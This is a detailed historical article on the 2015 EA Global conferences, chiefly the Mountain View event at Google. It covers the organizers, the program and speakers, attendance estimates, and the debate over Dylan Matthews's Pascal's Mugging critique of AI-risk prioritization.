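# EA Global 2015 at Google in Mountain View: organization, program and speakers

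## How the conference came about and who ran it

EA Global 2015 was a set of three effective altruism conferences, the first to be called EA Global. The largest took place at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, from July 31 to August 2. Smaller conferences followed in Melbourne and Oxford later in August. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity based in Oxford, ran the conferences and has run the series since. The Mountain View conference often appears as "San Francisco 2015" in later lists of talks.

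Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on them. In 2015 it was still young. The charity evaluator GiveWell dates from 2007, Giving What We Can (whose members pledge a tenth of their income) from 2009, and the careers advice group 80,000 Hours from 2011. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two of the movement's founders, told its history at the 2016 conference (Ord and MacAskill 2016). Ord recalled that the founders chose the words "effective altruism" in 2011 as part of the name of their new umbrella charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and were not sure that anyone would use them much.

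Effective altruists sort their work by cause area, a broad problem that someone may choose to work on. Luke Muehlhauser's *Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism* (2013) listed poverty reduction, animal suffering, the far future, and "meta" work such as building the movement. Poverty had the most support in the movement's first survey, in 2014, in which 813 respondents counted themselves as members. They could name several causes, and according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, 71% supported work on global poverty, 51% supported meta-charity, and 54% supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk".

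"X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Ord estimated the natural risk of extinction at less than 0.1% per century, and argued that the much greater man-made risk began with the stockpiling of thermonuclear weapons. Many effective altruists had come to worry about a newer risk, superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had drawn many of them to the subject.

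### The Summits of 2013 and 2014

EA Global replaced the Effective Altruism Summit, which had met twice in the San Francisco Bay Area. Leverage Research, a nonprofit in the same region, organized both summits. Leverage Research (2023) says it was founded in 2011 as "an experiment in research and coordination". Its staff chose their own projects and ended up working mostly on psychology, hoping to learn how to improve people, including themselves. Muehlhauser classified the group as meta effective altruism because it ran the Summit and a network of student groups and looked for "mind hacks" that might make effective altruists more effective.

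The first Summit ran from June 30 to July 6, 2013, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism*. It was more like a group holiday with scheduled sessions than a conference. In *Effective Altruism Summit*, Morgan described living in one house with 75 other effective altruists and being grateful at bedtime for a second house down the road. On the opening Sunday, eight organizations introduced themselves, and the philosopher Peter Singer spoke by Skype in the evening. The other keynote speakers were the investor Peter Thiel, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky. Writing a week later, Muehlhauser thanked Leverage Research for organizing and hosting the event.

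In 2014 the organizers split the gathering into two events. *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014) announced a small Retreat from July 27 to August 1, modeled on the previous year's gathering, followed by a larger, conference-style Summit on August 2 and 3. *Effective Altruism Summit is One Month Away* (2014) gave an expected attendance of 175 people in Berkeley and a full price of $600, with discounts for those who could not afford it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, gave four talks across the two events, and MIRI (2014) named Leverage Research as the organizer of both.

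So there is little doubt about who ran the Summits. How they passed to CEA is less clear.

### CEA takes over

In December 2014, Effective Altruism Outreach (EA Outreach), a new project within the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), asked the public for money, a month before it was due to run out of funds. It wanted £139,000 for its work in 2015. It had an expression of interest covering roughly half and needed to find at least £62,500 more. Its plans for 2015 included EA Global, "a reimagining of last year's EA Summit", with three linked conferences held at the same time on three continents.

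EA Outreach also meant to use the money to promote two books, one by MacAskill and one by Singer, and to launch an introductory website, a fellows' program, an essay competition and EA Ventures, a fund for new charities and start-ups. In the discussion under the appeal, a member of the team wrote that most of the money would go to the two books, EA Global and EA Ventures. Outside professionals would do much of the work on the books and the conference, which was how two people could hope to manage so many projects. One reader compared the plan to "throwing everything but the kitchen sink". The team answered that CEA usually tried many things in a new area and then expanded whatever worked, as it had done with 80,000 Hours.

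Readers raised two objections relevant to the conference. The first was about CEA's growing role in the movement. One commenter feared that CEA could become a single point of failure. Another said the Summit might be an example, since CEA seemed to be taking it over from Leverage Research. This commenter added that the takeover made sense if the event would not have happened otherwise. EA Outreach replied that CEA employed a smaller share of the people working on effective altruism than ever before, and that it was becoming an incubator whose projects could leave.

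The other objection was practical. Leverage Research had needed a large push to stage the earlier Summits, and more events under one name meant more chances for an odd incident to embarrass the movement. Kerry Vaughan, who coordinated EA Outreach's work with the movement, conceded that more sites made an incident more likely. But Vaughan expected it to do less damage, because trouble at one of three events could pass as an isolated case, whereas trouble at the year's only event would seem to represent all of effective altruism. Vaughan also promised to vet the people running each event, hire an event planner, and cut some components of the program. The team's greatest worry about EA Global was that too few people would buy tickets and the event would lose a lot of money. Holding it on three continents was partly a remedy for this, because fewer people would have to travel far.

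Nothing in the exchange suggests a quarrel over Leverage Research giving up the Summit. EA Outreach described Tyler Alterman, "from Leverage", as working so closely with it that Alterman almost seemed part of the team, and Vaughan was taking regular advice from people with experience of the earlier events. "Takeover" is therefore probably too strong a word if it implies that one set of people replaced another. According to its own history, Leverage Research decided in June 2014 to concentrate on psychological training. That would have left less room for running conferences, though the connection to the handover is inferred from the dates.

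### What the organizers announced in 2015

By the time the organizers published dates, they no longer planned to hold the three conferences at the same time. The first would run from July 31 to August 2 at Google, the second from August 14 to 16 in Melbourne, and the third from August 28 to 30 at Oxford University's Saïd Business School. The organizers said they had expanded from one event to three because the movement had spread around the world, and they encouraged people to attend more than one, since the program and participants would differ. A reader of the announcement pointed out that the Mountain View conference fell on the same weekend as the National Animal Rights Conference.

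Admission was by application. Each site had only a few hundred places, while the organizers estimated the movement at several thousand people and planned to market the event to other groups too. In July, *New EA Global* (tyleralterman, 2015) announced the Oxford program, invited readers to nominate friends, and said the price was $200 lower than the year before, with "extensive financial aid". The Summit's full price had been $600, which implies a ticket price of $400.

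The timing of the Mountain View conference suited the rest of EA Outreach's plan. Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* had both come out shortly before, so readers newly curious about effective altruism could attend the conference next.

### The organizers and Google

The press treated Alterman as the head of the event. HuffPost's preview, *Elon Musk To Address 'Nerd Altruists' At Google HQ*, called Alterman "president of EA Global" and quoted no other organizer. Vaughan was the senior figure within EA Outreach, and the team called Vaughan its CEO by the end of the year. Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) opens with Cat Lavigne, who helped organize the Mountain View edition, addressing the attendees there. Oliver Habryka helped with both the 2014 Summit and EA Global.

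Effective Altruism Outreach handled three conferences, two book campaigns and a fund with a very small staff. In its year-end appeal, Effective Altruism Outreach (2015) reported having three people at the start of 2015. Habryka, writing in the organization's *What EAO has been doing, what it is planning to do*, gave a slightly different account, with fewer than three people for most of the year, growing to six. Local effective altruists in Australia worked with the staff on the Melbourne edition.

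Habryka also said that CEA had founded EA Outreach to make the movement grow fast, but that by the end of 2015 the team no longer thought growth alone was the right goal and wanted to understand and steer the movement. Several people from the 2015 programs helped fund this work. Singer, Tallinn and the trader Matt Wage were among the donors who had given EA Outreach $353,500 by the time of its winter fundraiser.

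Google provided the venue, its Quad Campus in Mountain View, and one of the featured speakers, Jacqueline Fuller, the head of its philanthropic arm, Google.org. Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at CEA wrote in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that Fuller directed $100 million a year of Google's money toward education, development and renewable energy. Alterman told HuffPost that there were probably more effective altruists at Google than at any other company in the world, which may explain why the conference met there. The organizers' published accounts and the press coverage do not establish whether Google charged for the space or gave money, or which employees arranged the booking. Providing a venue and a speaker is not enough to call Google a sponsor or co-organizer.

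### Melbourne, Oxford and the attendance figures

The Melbourne edition had a strong philosophical side. Singer spoke on how to be more effective in philanthropy in *The most good you should do* (2015), and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves spoke on how to choose between causes in *Repugnant Interventions* (2015). Both also sat on a panel, *Philosophy and effective altruism* (2015), with Justin Oakley, who works on virtue ethics, and David Pearce, a philosopher known for writing on abolishing suffering. For Oxford, Alterman advertised the behavioral economist Dan Ariely and Tallinn. Charities that effective altruists recommended also took part in the Oxford event. Kate Grant, chief executive of the Fistula Foundation, which pays for surgery for women with childbirth injuries, spoke about the group's efficiency and openness, according to its *CEO Kate Grant Speaks at Oxford University*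 (2015).

The usual attendance figures are about 400 people in Mountain View, 300 in Oxford and 100 in Melbourne. Wikipedia's article on the series gave them in October 2016, citing a Huffington Post report by Melody Guan. The Future of Life Institute's short biography, *Melody Guan*, lists the chair of Harvard Effective Altruism alongside work for The Huffington Post, so Guan was not an outside observer. The report's date is a bigger problem, because it appeared on August 3, 2015, the day after the Mountain View conference closed and eleven days before the Melbourne one opened. If the Melbourne and Oxford figures come from it, they were forecasts. By March 2026 the Wikipedia article, *Effective Altruism Global*, no longer gave attendance for 2015.

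EA Outreach reported that total attendance across the three conferences was up 400% on the 2014 Summit, but did not publish a headcount. Based on the 175 people expected in 2014, a 400% increase would mean 875 attendees, or 700 if the team meant four times as many. The figures attributed to Guan add up to 800, which is roughly consistent with the reported growth. The comparison is imprecise because the 175 was an estimate made a month before the Summit, and the 2015 total may count people twice if they followed the organizers' suggestion to attend two of the conferences.

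## What was on the program and who spoke

The fullest list of sessions in Mountain View comes from Jeff Kaufman, one of the speakers. He indexed 31 sessions in *EA Global Videos* (Kaufman, 2015) in November 2015 because the recordings were on a Vimeo channel where few people would think to look. He marked five whole sessions and four single talks as missing because there was no recording to link to.

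This is an attendee's list, not the official program. Kaufman seems to have made part of it by ear, since one name among the community talks appears only as "unintelligible". The list omits most of the workshops. When the organizers posted recordings on the EA Forum on August 28, they numbered the talks within each session. They labeled the talks by Kaufman's two policy speakers "Policy change II" and "Policy change III", so Kaufman probably missed a first speaker. The organizers also listed Ajeya Cotra on the panel about running a local chapter, but Kaufman did not.

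At least one announced speaker is also absent. HuffPost's preview named Olivia Fox Cabane, author of *The Charisma Myth*, a book on how to become charismatic. Alterman conceded that the choice was counterintuitive, but argued that recruiting talented people to important problems is among the most effective things anyone can do, and that charisma helps with it. The EA Forum's wiki entry, *Effective Altruism Global*, lists Cabane as a past speaker without giving a year, so Cabane may have led a session in 2015 that nobody filmed.

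Otherwise the preview was fairly accurate. It began with Elon Musk, who was to discuss advanced AI as the "biggest existential threat" to humanity. It then covered farm animals, cash transfers to the very poor, choosing a career to earn money to give away, and the Open Philanthropy Project's work on neglected policy areas. Kaufman's index lists a session or a speaker for each of these.

### Opening, tracks and updates

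William MacAskill opened the conference with an introduction to effective altruism, its virtues and its history, and Alterman gave a talk on how to get the most out of the weekend. Rob Wiblin of CEA then introduced the "Big Picture" track, Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours introduced "What to Do", and Kerry Vaughan introduced "The Future of EA". Kaufman did not sort the sessions by track, and only Nick Bostrom's talk has a track name, "Big Picture".

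Sixteen organizations reported on their work in two blocks of eight. The first block consisted of GiveWell, the Open Philanthropy Project, The Life You Can Save, MIRI, the Global Priorities Project, GiveDirectly, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. The second had Charity Science, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, CEA, the Center for Applied Rationality, Animal Charity Evaluators, Leverage Research and EA Action.

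MacAskill also closed the conference, with "The State of the EA Union". According to the organizers' summary, titled *Will MacAskill*, the talk was about overcoming obstacles within effective altruism on the way to a future in which most world leaders devote their lives to maximizing happiness and minimizing suffering. Like this talk, most of the recorded talks have only a one- or two-sentence summary and no transcript, though Kaufman's own talk is an exception.

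### Global poverty

Kaufman was a late substitute who expected to sit on a panel and learned about two hours beforehand that the slot was for a talk. He later wrote up the talk as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), and thought the text was probably closer to his real views than what he had said on the day.

It starts from what rich countries will pay to save a life. Britain's National Health Service funds a treatment if it costs less than about $50,000 per year of healthy life. The US Environmental Protection Agency will require measures that cost up to $9.1 million per death avoided. Kaufman compared these thresholds with GiveWell's rough estimates for poor countries of about $2,300 per life saved with bed nets against malaria and about $75 per healthy year from deworming. On those figures, a dollar goes about 4,000 times further on bed nets than at the American threshold, and nearly 700 times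 further on deworming than at the British one. The inputs are loose, and Kaufman noted that the American and British thresholds together imply a lifespan of 180 years, but could not explain why.

Kaufman then compared poverty with the other causes people at the conference favored. Kaufman argued that governments already handle well-understood existential risks, such as asteroids, while nobody can tell whether work on the neglected ones, such as AI, is helping. Researchers might prove theorems they think a safe AI would need, and mathematicians might admire the results, but nothing would reveal it if the researchers had chosen the wrong theorems. A bed net charity, by contrast, can run experiments and correct itself. Kaufman called this a feedback loop and thought that people without one tend to drift.

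Animal charities can have good feedback loops, so the choice there depended mainly on how much one values animals compared with humans, and Kaufman valued humans much more. A secondary and admittedly speculative reason was that a child cured of parasites, unlike a pig spared the factory farm, will go on to earn more and help others. Kaufman favored spending half of one's effort on building the movement, but warned that a movement devoted only to growth could not later switch to helping.

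Early the next year, *On 'Why Global Poverty?' and Arguments from Unobservable Impacts* replied to the argument about AI. It accepted that nobody can test an intervention against extinction by trying it repeatedly, but argued that well-founded confidence is still possible. It noted that the founders of the Against Malaria Foundation also had to choose bed nets before they saw their own program work. It added that if nobody knows how to judge work against extinction, learning how may itself be the most valuable project.

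Kaufman eventually agreed with much of this. In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022), Kaufman wrote that the original criticism was aimed mainly at MIRI's approach, and that the talk had overlooked research into the neglected risks as a candidate in its own right. Kaufman had also lost confidence in governments, partly after watching their response to the pandemic. By then Kaufman thought that someone leaving a high-paying job to do direct work would probably achieve more on existential risk than on poverty, depending on personal fit. This did not extend to donations, because the good projects on existential risk were short of people more than money. The feedback-loop objection was therefore partly valid against one style of AI research in 2015, but it was a weak reason for setting aside the whole cause.

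The other two poverty speakers discussed how to choose among charities. Eva Vivalt's organization, AidGrade, pools the results of many evaluations of aid programs and updates the analysis as new ones appear. EA Global's *Eva Vivalt* (2015) describes a talk on this work and on how hard it is to find out whether a program is effective. Kaufman had claimed that the best poverty charities are probably far better than typical ones, but the size of that gap was still unsettled. A commenter in *August Open Thread*, an EA Forum discussion that began as the conference opened, relayed Vivalt's request for help converting AidGrade's data to show how widely cost-effectiveness varies.

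Michael Faye spoke for GiveDirectly, which gives large, unconditional sums of cash to extremely poor people in Africa. According to EA Global's *Michael Faye* (2015), he argued that direct giving is useful both as a benchmark for other programs and as a form of aid that can grow very large.

### Animal advocacy

Jacy Anthis of Animal Charity Evaluators (whom the organizers listed as Jacy Reese), Jeff Sebo of the University of North Carolina and Nick Cooney of The Humane League shared the session on animals. Cooney took an approach similar to Kaufman's and surveyed what current efforts cost per animal affected, according to the summary *Nick Cooney*. Much less survives of the other two talks. A livestream viewer remembered Sebo starting by saying he was grateful to be there and remarking on how smart everyone was.

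HuffPost's preview of the conference presented the case for helping farm animals, reporting that Americans kill over 9 billion of them a year for food, nearly all from factory farms, and that even large animal welfare groups spend relatively little on them.

Uma Valeti gave a fourth talk on animals in a separate session called "Biology & Technology". Kaufman listed Valeti with New Harvest, which funds research meant to make animal products obsolete. *Uma Valeti* summarizes the talk as a case for using biotechnology to reduce animal suffering. Peter Singer's talk on animal ethics went online with the Mountain View recordings, but Kaufman did not list it. Singer spoke at the Melbourne event and probably gave the talk there.

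### Existential risk

Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave a talk called "Astronomical Stakes". EA Global's *Nick Bostrom* (2015) describes the talk's subject as the opportunity costs of delayed technological development. The longer, AI-generated abstract of Bostrom's *Astronomical stakes* (2015) describes reducing existential risk as the overriding priority for effective altruists. Bostrom started from the "cosmic endowment", the finite but enormous amount of happiness that the universe could support. The two descriptions are compatible because delay wastes some of this endowment, but extinction forfeits all that remains of it.

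According to the same abstract, Bostrom answered objections from infinite ethics (how to compare outcomes if the universe contains infinite value) and from the possibility that we live in a simulation. He also allowed that ordinary charity, such as handing out bed nets, might reduce existential risk effectively, and he recommended a range of approaches, including work on AI safety. The abstract is an automatic summary and so is weak evidence for the details, but if it is right about bed nets, Bostrom's talk was less opposed to Kaufman's than the titles suggest.

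Bostrom, Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and MIRI's Nate Soares spoke on the superintelligence panel, and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute moderated. Musk had given $10 million in January to start an AI safety research program, and Russell had drafted an open letter calling for such research.

A third session, "How to make a difference in X-Risk", seems from its title to have been more practical. Its speakers were Soares, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project and Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute. Kaufman found no recording of it.

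### Choosing causes, policy and careers

Several sessions covered how to decide what to work on. In the session on prioritization research, Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project used nuclear weapons policy to demonstrate a "shallow" evaluation of a cause, according to *Nick Beckstead*. The talks by Geoff Anders of Leverage Research and by Cotton-Barratt in that session are missing. Holden Karnofsky had a separate session on the Open Philanthropy Project.

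Rajesh Mirchandani of the Center for Global Development described moving from journalism into policy work and discussed how global policy changes can help the poor (*Rajesh Mirchandani*). The index lists one other policy speaker, Matthew Gentzel.

Todd's session was about what mistakes effective altruists were making in their careers. It has no recording either, and neither does the talk by Matt Wage, the trader who had also donated to EA Outreach. HuffPost presented Wage as the model of "earning to give." Wage turned down postgraduate study at Oxford to work on Wall Street and gave away over $100,000, about half of pretax income, in the first year.

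Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, Ben Hoffman of GiveWell and Matt Fallshaw of the company Bellroy spoke on rationality. Andrew Critch and McKenzie Amodei led a session on handling intellectual disagreement. The economist Robin Hanson and the psychologist Joshua Greene discussed the nature of altruism.

### Money, media and the movement

Jacqueline Fuller introduced Google.org's work and discussed how companies can apply effective altruism to their giving. A panel on funding models included Fuller's colleague Brigitte Gosselink, Vaughan, the investor Bryan Johnson and Jason Matheny of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

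Mirchandani moderated the media panel, with Nico Pitney of HuffPost, Dylan Matthews of Vox and Laura Gamse of The Life You Can Save. HuffPost and Vox also covered the conference. On another panel, the blogger Tim Urban, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich discussed how to communicate complex ideas.

Much of the remaining program was about effective altruism itself. In a talk on developing the movement, summarized in *Kerry Vaughan*, Vaughan asked what "existential risks" the movement faced. Julia Wise, who sat on a panel about life as an effective altruist, recalled in CEA's *10 Years of EA Global* (2025) that someone at that first conference had presented a vision of local groups all over the world.

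### The balance between causes

Existential risk had three sessions of its own, with seven speakers, not counting the moderator. Bostrom and Soares each spoke twice. Poverty and animal advocacy had one session each, with three speakers.

Existential risk was less prominent in the organization updates, which included more groups working on poverty. Five of the sixteen groups worked mainly on poverty or raised money for it: GiveWell, The Life You Can Save, GiveDirectly, Charity Science and Giving What We Can. Three worked on existential risk and one on animals. The other seven served several causes or the movement as a whole.

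Including the mixed sessions adds Mirchandani to the speakers on poverty and Valeti to those on animals. It also adds Beckstead to existential risk, because of the nuclear example, along with Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who spoke on biology and technology. These last two are judgment calls, because Beckstead's main subject was a method, and Snyder-Beattie's talk has no recording, so the only hint of its content is his employer, the Future of Humanity Institute.

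| Cause area | Places in its own sessions | Organization updates | Places in mixed sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 9 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Global poverty | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Animal advocacy | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

On the wider count, existential risk's lead over poverty shrinks from three to one to about one and a half to one, while its lead over animal advocacy hardly changes. The totals probably overstate poverty's share of the program, since an update in a block of eight was presumably much shorter than a talk. Kaufman gave no times, rooms or audience sizes, so a panel with Musk counts the same here as a session in a side room.

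Matthews later complained in Vox that AI had taken up too much of the conference. Of the three sessions on existential risk, only the superintelligence panel was explicitly about AI, though Soares and Krakovna, who took part in the practical session, came from groups concerned with AI.

The official videos give a very different impression of the conference. Eight of the nine speaking slots on existential risk were in sessions that Kaufman marked as missing. That August, EA Global posted all three poverty talks and two of the three animal talks from the dedicated sessions, but only Bostrom's talk on existential risk.

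Sessions about the effective altruism movement itself had more speaking slots than the sessions on any one of these causes. The sessions on media, life as an effective altruist, community, local chapters and movement development had 14 in total, excluding moderators, or 15 counting Cotra.

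## The superintelligence panel and the dispute over the conference's focus

The superintelligence panel met on August 1, the second day in Mountain View. Its moderator, Daniel Dewey, had announced on the EA Forum that it would cover the relationship between effective altruism, astronomical stakes and AI. He invited readers to send in questions and promised to include some of them in the discussion.

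One reader asked the panelists whether AI safety was shorter of researchers or money, now that Musk had given $10 million and MIRI was raising funds to hire. Another said charity evaluators still seemed hesitant to recommend the cause, citing Holden Karnofsky's long 2012 critique of MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute), and asked what the panelists were doing to change that. Others asked why people so seldom discussed regulating, delaying or stopping AI development, and whether governments should start coordinating.

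One contributor thought that slow, expensive computer hardware would make the arrival of human-level AI more gradual, and suggested that Musk hire chip researchers away to work on batteries or rockets. The contributor admitted that this could only help for a while, because wages for chip researchers would rise and draw more students into the field. The contributor also doubted that AI would suddenly improve much faster on reaching human level, reasoning that the world's AI researchers had not produced extremely fast progress and that there was no reason to expect it from a machine only as capable as they were.

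The bluntest question was whether humanity was more likely to be wiped out with human-level AI or without it. People who build AI still disagree about the danger. In August 2026 a senior executive at Google DeepMind said the chance of human extinction from AI was "not zero" but disagreed with a prediction by Musk, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out…* (2026).

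Melody Guan and Tess Townsend both reported on the panel on August 3. Guan, in the Huffington Post, quoted Stuart Russell as saying that AI research should be about "building intelligent systems that benefit the human ...". Townsend's headline in Inc. summarized Musk's message as that AI is going to happen and people should prepare for it. If that summary is fair, Musk had little interest in the forum's question about stopping AI, and he and Russell were both asking how to make it turn out well.

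The contributions of Nick Bostrom and of Nate Soares, who had recently become head of MIRI, are harder to reconstruct. A forum user called Xerxes asked for a video of the panel in the September open thread and again in October, and Kaufman's index still listed the recording as missing in November.

### Matthews's argument

Most people who did not attend the panel learned about it from Dylan Matthews's August 10 article in Vox. Matthews, who had spoken on the conference's media panel, credited GiveWell with work that had already saved lives and praised effective altruists for taking factory farming seriously. But he left the conference worried that the movement was turning from global poverty to "funding computer science research" against an AI apocalypse.

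He attributed this to the movement's membership, which he described as very white, very male and dominated by people from the technology industry. "At the risk of overgeneralizing," he wrote, the computer science majors had convinced each other that computer science research was the best way to save the world. Several attendees had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

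This argument gives a reason for suspicion, since people should look twice at a conclusion that makes their own profession the most important in the world. But it is about why people hold a belief, so it cannot show that the belief is false. Matthews also worried about "meta" work. He wrote that a movement that took this too far would become very good at expanding itself but not necessarily at helping anyone. Kaufman gave a similar warning in the talk on poverty.

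Third, Matthews attacked the reasoning itself. When he questioned whether anybody could do much about AI risk, the usual answer was that so many people might live in the future that even a minute chance of success would outweigh anything done about poverty. Matthews replied with a thought experiment, reprinted in the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), in which a wizard tells you that humans are about to go extinct unless you give him $10 for a magical spell. You are almost certain that this is nonsense, but by the same reasoning you should pay, because even a tiny chance that he is right, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, outweighs the $10. Philosophers call this kind of case Pascal's Mugging, and Matthews thought it was a huge problem for anyone who wanted to put extinction ahead of every other cause.

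### The arithmetic

The argument relies on expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. Matthews took his figures from Bostrom's 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", and the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the passage at length in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). Bostrom estimated that the future could hold 10⁵² human lives of 100 years each, assuming that people learn to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains on computers.

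Bostrom then supposed that this estimate had only a 1% chance of being correct, and that somebody reduced the risk of extinction by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point", or 10⁻²⁰. The expected benefit is:

10⁵² lives × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom stated a smaller benefit of a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. The inputs that Matthews quoted yield ten billion times that figure. Matthews changed Bostrom's "times" to "more", writing that the reduction in risk would save "100 billion more lives" than preventing the genocide of a billion people, which is only about 10¹¹ lives in all. He also dropped a zero when writing the reduction as a decimal. In the wizard example, he gave the expected benefit as 10³² lives, which is correct for 10⁵² lives and a probability of 10⁻²⁰, without the 1% discount.

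None of these mistakes affects the conclusion, and nobody in the debate seems to have been troubled by them. That gives Matthews some support, because people aren't relying much on a calculation if its answer can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without anyone needing to change their mind.

The assumption about the size of the future matters much more. Matthews also gave a more modest estimate, which Boing Boing (2015) reprinted, that about 3 quadrillion people (3 × 10¹⁵) will ever have lived if humanity lasts another 50 million years and current trends hold. He then said that nobody could tell whether a $1,000 donation to MIRI would reduce the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷ or by some far smaller amount.

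The table below applies the 10⁻¹⁷ guess to each estimate of the future and gives the reduction in risk at which the donation would do as much good as bed nets. At the $2,300 per life that Kaufman cited from GiveWell, $1,000 spent on nets saves about 0.43 lives.

| Assumed future | Expected lives saved by a reduction of 10⁻¹⁷ | Reduction needed to match bed nets |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵² lives, taken as certain | 10³⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁵³ |
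| 10⁵² lives, with a 1% chance of being correct | 10³³ | 4 × 10⁻⁵¹ |
| 3 × 10¹⁵ lives | 0.03 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

With Bostrom's future, the donation to MIRI saves more expected lives than bed nets at practically any probability anyone would write down. With the smaller future, bed nets save about fourteen times as many on the same guess. The donation could still do more good than bed nets in the smaller future, because reducing the risk by one part in a trillion would save an expected 3,000 lives, but the choice of probability then needs an argument.

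Philosophers still dispute whether estimates of the future population should start from the theoretical capacity of the universe or from conventional demographic projections. The interview with David Thorstad in *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk* discusses this question. Every row of the table also counts a future life as equal to a present one, an assumption many people would reject.

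### The replies

Alexander agreed that Pascal's Mugging was shaky philosophy, but said that the people concerned about AI did not depend on it or use it very often. This is hard to reconcile with what Matthews heard at the conference, unless the attendees he met were less careful than the researchers. That is quite possible at an event with several hundred people, many of them new to the subject.

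Alexander objected mainly to the smaller of the two probabilities, which he counted as 10⁻⁶⁶. To show how small that is, he described a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. This all happens on the day that a presidential election between Trump and Sanders ends in an exact tie, and the researcher is holding his second winning lottery ticket in a row. Alexander multiplied rough odds for each event and got 10⁻⁶⁵, so anyone who seriously gives a donation to MIRI a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of working must think the tornado story is ten times more likely. He argued that made-up numbers can be useful, but only if the person making them up checks that they are remotely believable.

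He is right about 10⁻⁶⁶, and the example is a good one, but it rules out only the most extreme number. It gives no reason to choose 10⁻¹⁷ over 10⁻²⁵, or over one in a million, and Matthews's complaint was that nobody had evidence for choosing. The choice matters a great deal on the smaller estimate of the future but hardly at all on Bostrom's, because all of these probabilities are then far above the break-even point.

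Alexander also argued for consistency. Effective altruism began with the idea that people should at least consider trusting the math when it gives a strange answer. Matthews accepted this for chickens, though many people find concern for chickens as odd as worrying about AI. If effective altruists could dismiss existential risk because it looked strange and put off newcomers, they could dismiss animal welfare for the same reasons. Alexander did not fully follow the math himself. He gave less than a third of his donations to existential risk and admitted he could not justify the figure.

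Ryan Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI risk* (2015) went further and denied that the case for AI safety needed tiny probabilities. Carey noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had invented Pascal's Mugging as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice, and that MIRI had rejected such arguments years before. He borrowed a comparison from Rob Wiblin, who had introduced one of the conference's tracks. A volunteer on an American presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result, yet nobody considers volunteering a case of Pascal's Mugging. Carey thought it would take a lot of argument to show that every proposed way of reducing AI risk had worse odds than that.

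The comparison shows that acting on a small probability can be sensible, but it is less convincing as an estimate. The odds for a campaign volunteer come from vote totals and the number of volunteers in past elections. AI safety had no such record, which is the same problem Kaufman raised about feedback loops. Carey also argued that someone deeply uncertain about Matthews's doubts should guess "somewhere closer to 50%". That may be reasonable for a question such as whether human-level AI is possible, but it is a poor guide to whether one donation, or even one research program, will prevent extinction. One commenter similarly objected that Carey had undersold the point about missing evidence.

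Carey made a stronger case on two other points. Matthews had suggested that AI safety work could backfire, because the obvious way to do it was more AI research, which might bring the danger closer. Carey answered that the field also included forecasting, strategy and talking to politicians, and that its technical aim was to advance safety faster than raw capability. He cited a recent talk in which Russell had favored less work on fine-tuning deep neural networks and more on getting machines to infer people's goals from their behavior, which is usually called inverse reinforcement learning.

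He also replied to the charge of self-interest. Critics call people worried about AI uninformed if they are not computer scientists and self-serving if they are. The panel fitted neither description very well. Bostrom began as a philosopher, and Russell was an established AI professor before he took up the subject.

Carey did not think future people had to count equally with present ones. If each of the next dozen generations matters only a tenth as much as the people alive now, together they still matter 1.2 times as much, even without population growth. This argument is far more modest than the one from 10⁵² lives and easier to believe. It shows that extinction would be much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, but it cannot justify pursuing a negligible chance of preventing extinction.

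CEA's reply was more conciliatory. Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague wrote the "big tent" article after discussing Matthews's points with several others, including Nick Beckstead and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had spoken in Mountain View. The others had not seen the final draft, so the article gave only the two writers' views. They accepted that the movement could be more diverse and that there was "some truth" in the complaint that it was self-congratulatory, but insisted that effective altruists focused on AI were in the minority.

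They rejected the "rounding error" remark, writing that dismissing the suffering of people in poverty was "not defensible" and that reducing poverty also helps the long-term future, because healthier people become better educated and more productive. The second point does not rebut the attendees Matthews had met, who could agree that bed nets have good long-term effects and still say that those effects are small compared with preventing extinction. The better answer, which came up in the comments, was that effective altruists talk too much about the single best cause for the next dollar. Many people who would not give their own money to an AI charity would still want somebody to fund such work.

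### Whether Matthews changed his mind

Matthews kept covering effective altruism for Vox, and his criticism shifted. In *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* (2022), he wrote that things had "indeed gotten weird" and that the movement had become more powerful and more idiosyncratic than when he encountered it in 2013. He also admitted that he found the movement hard to write about dispassionately.

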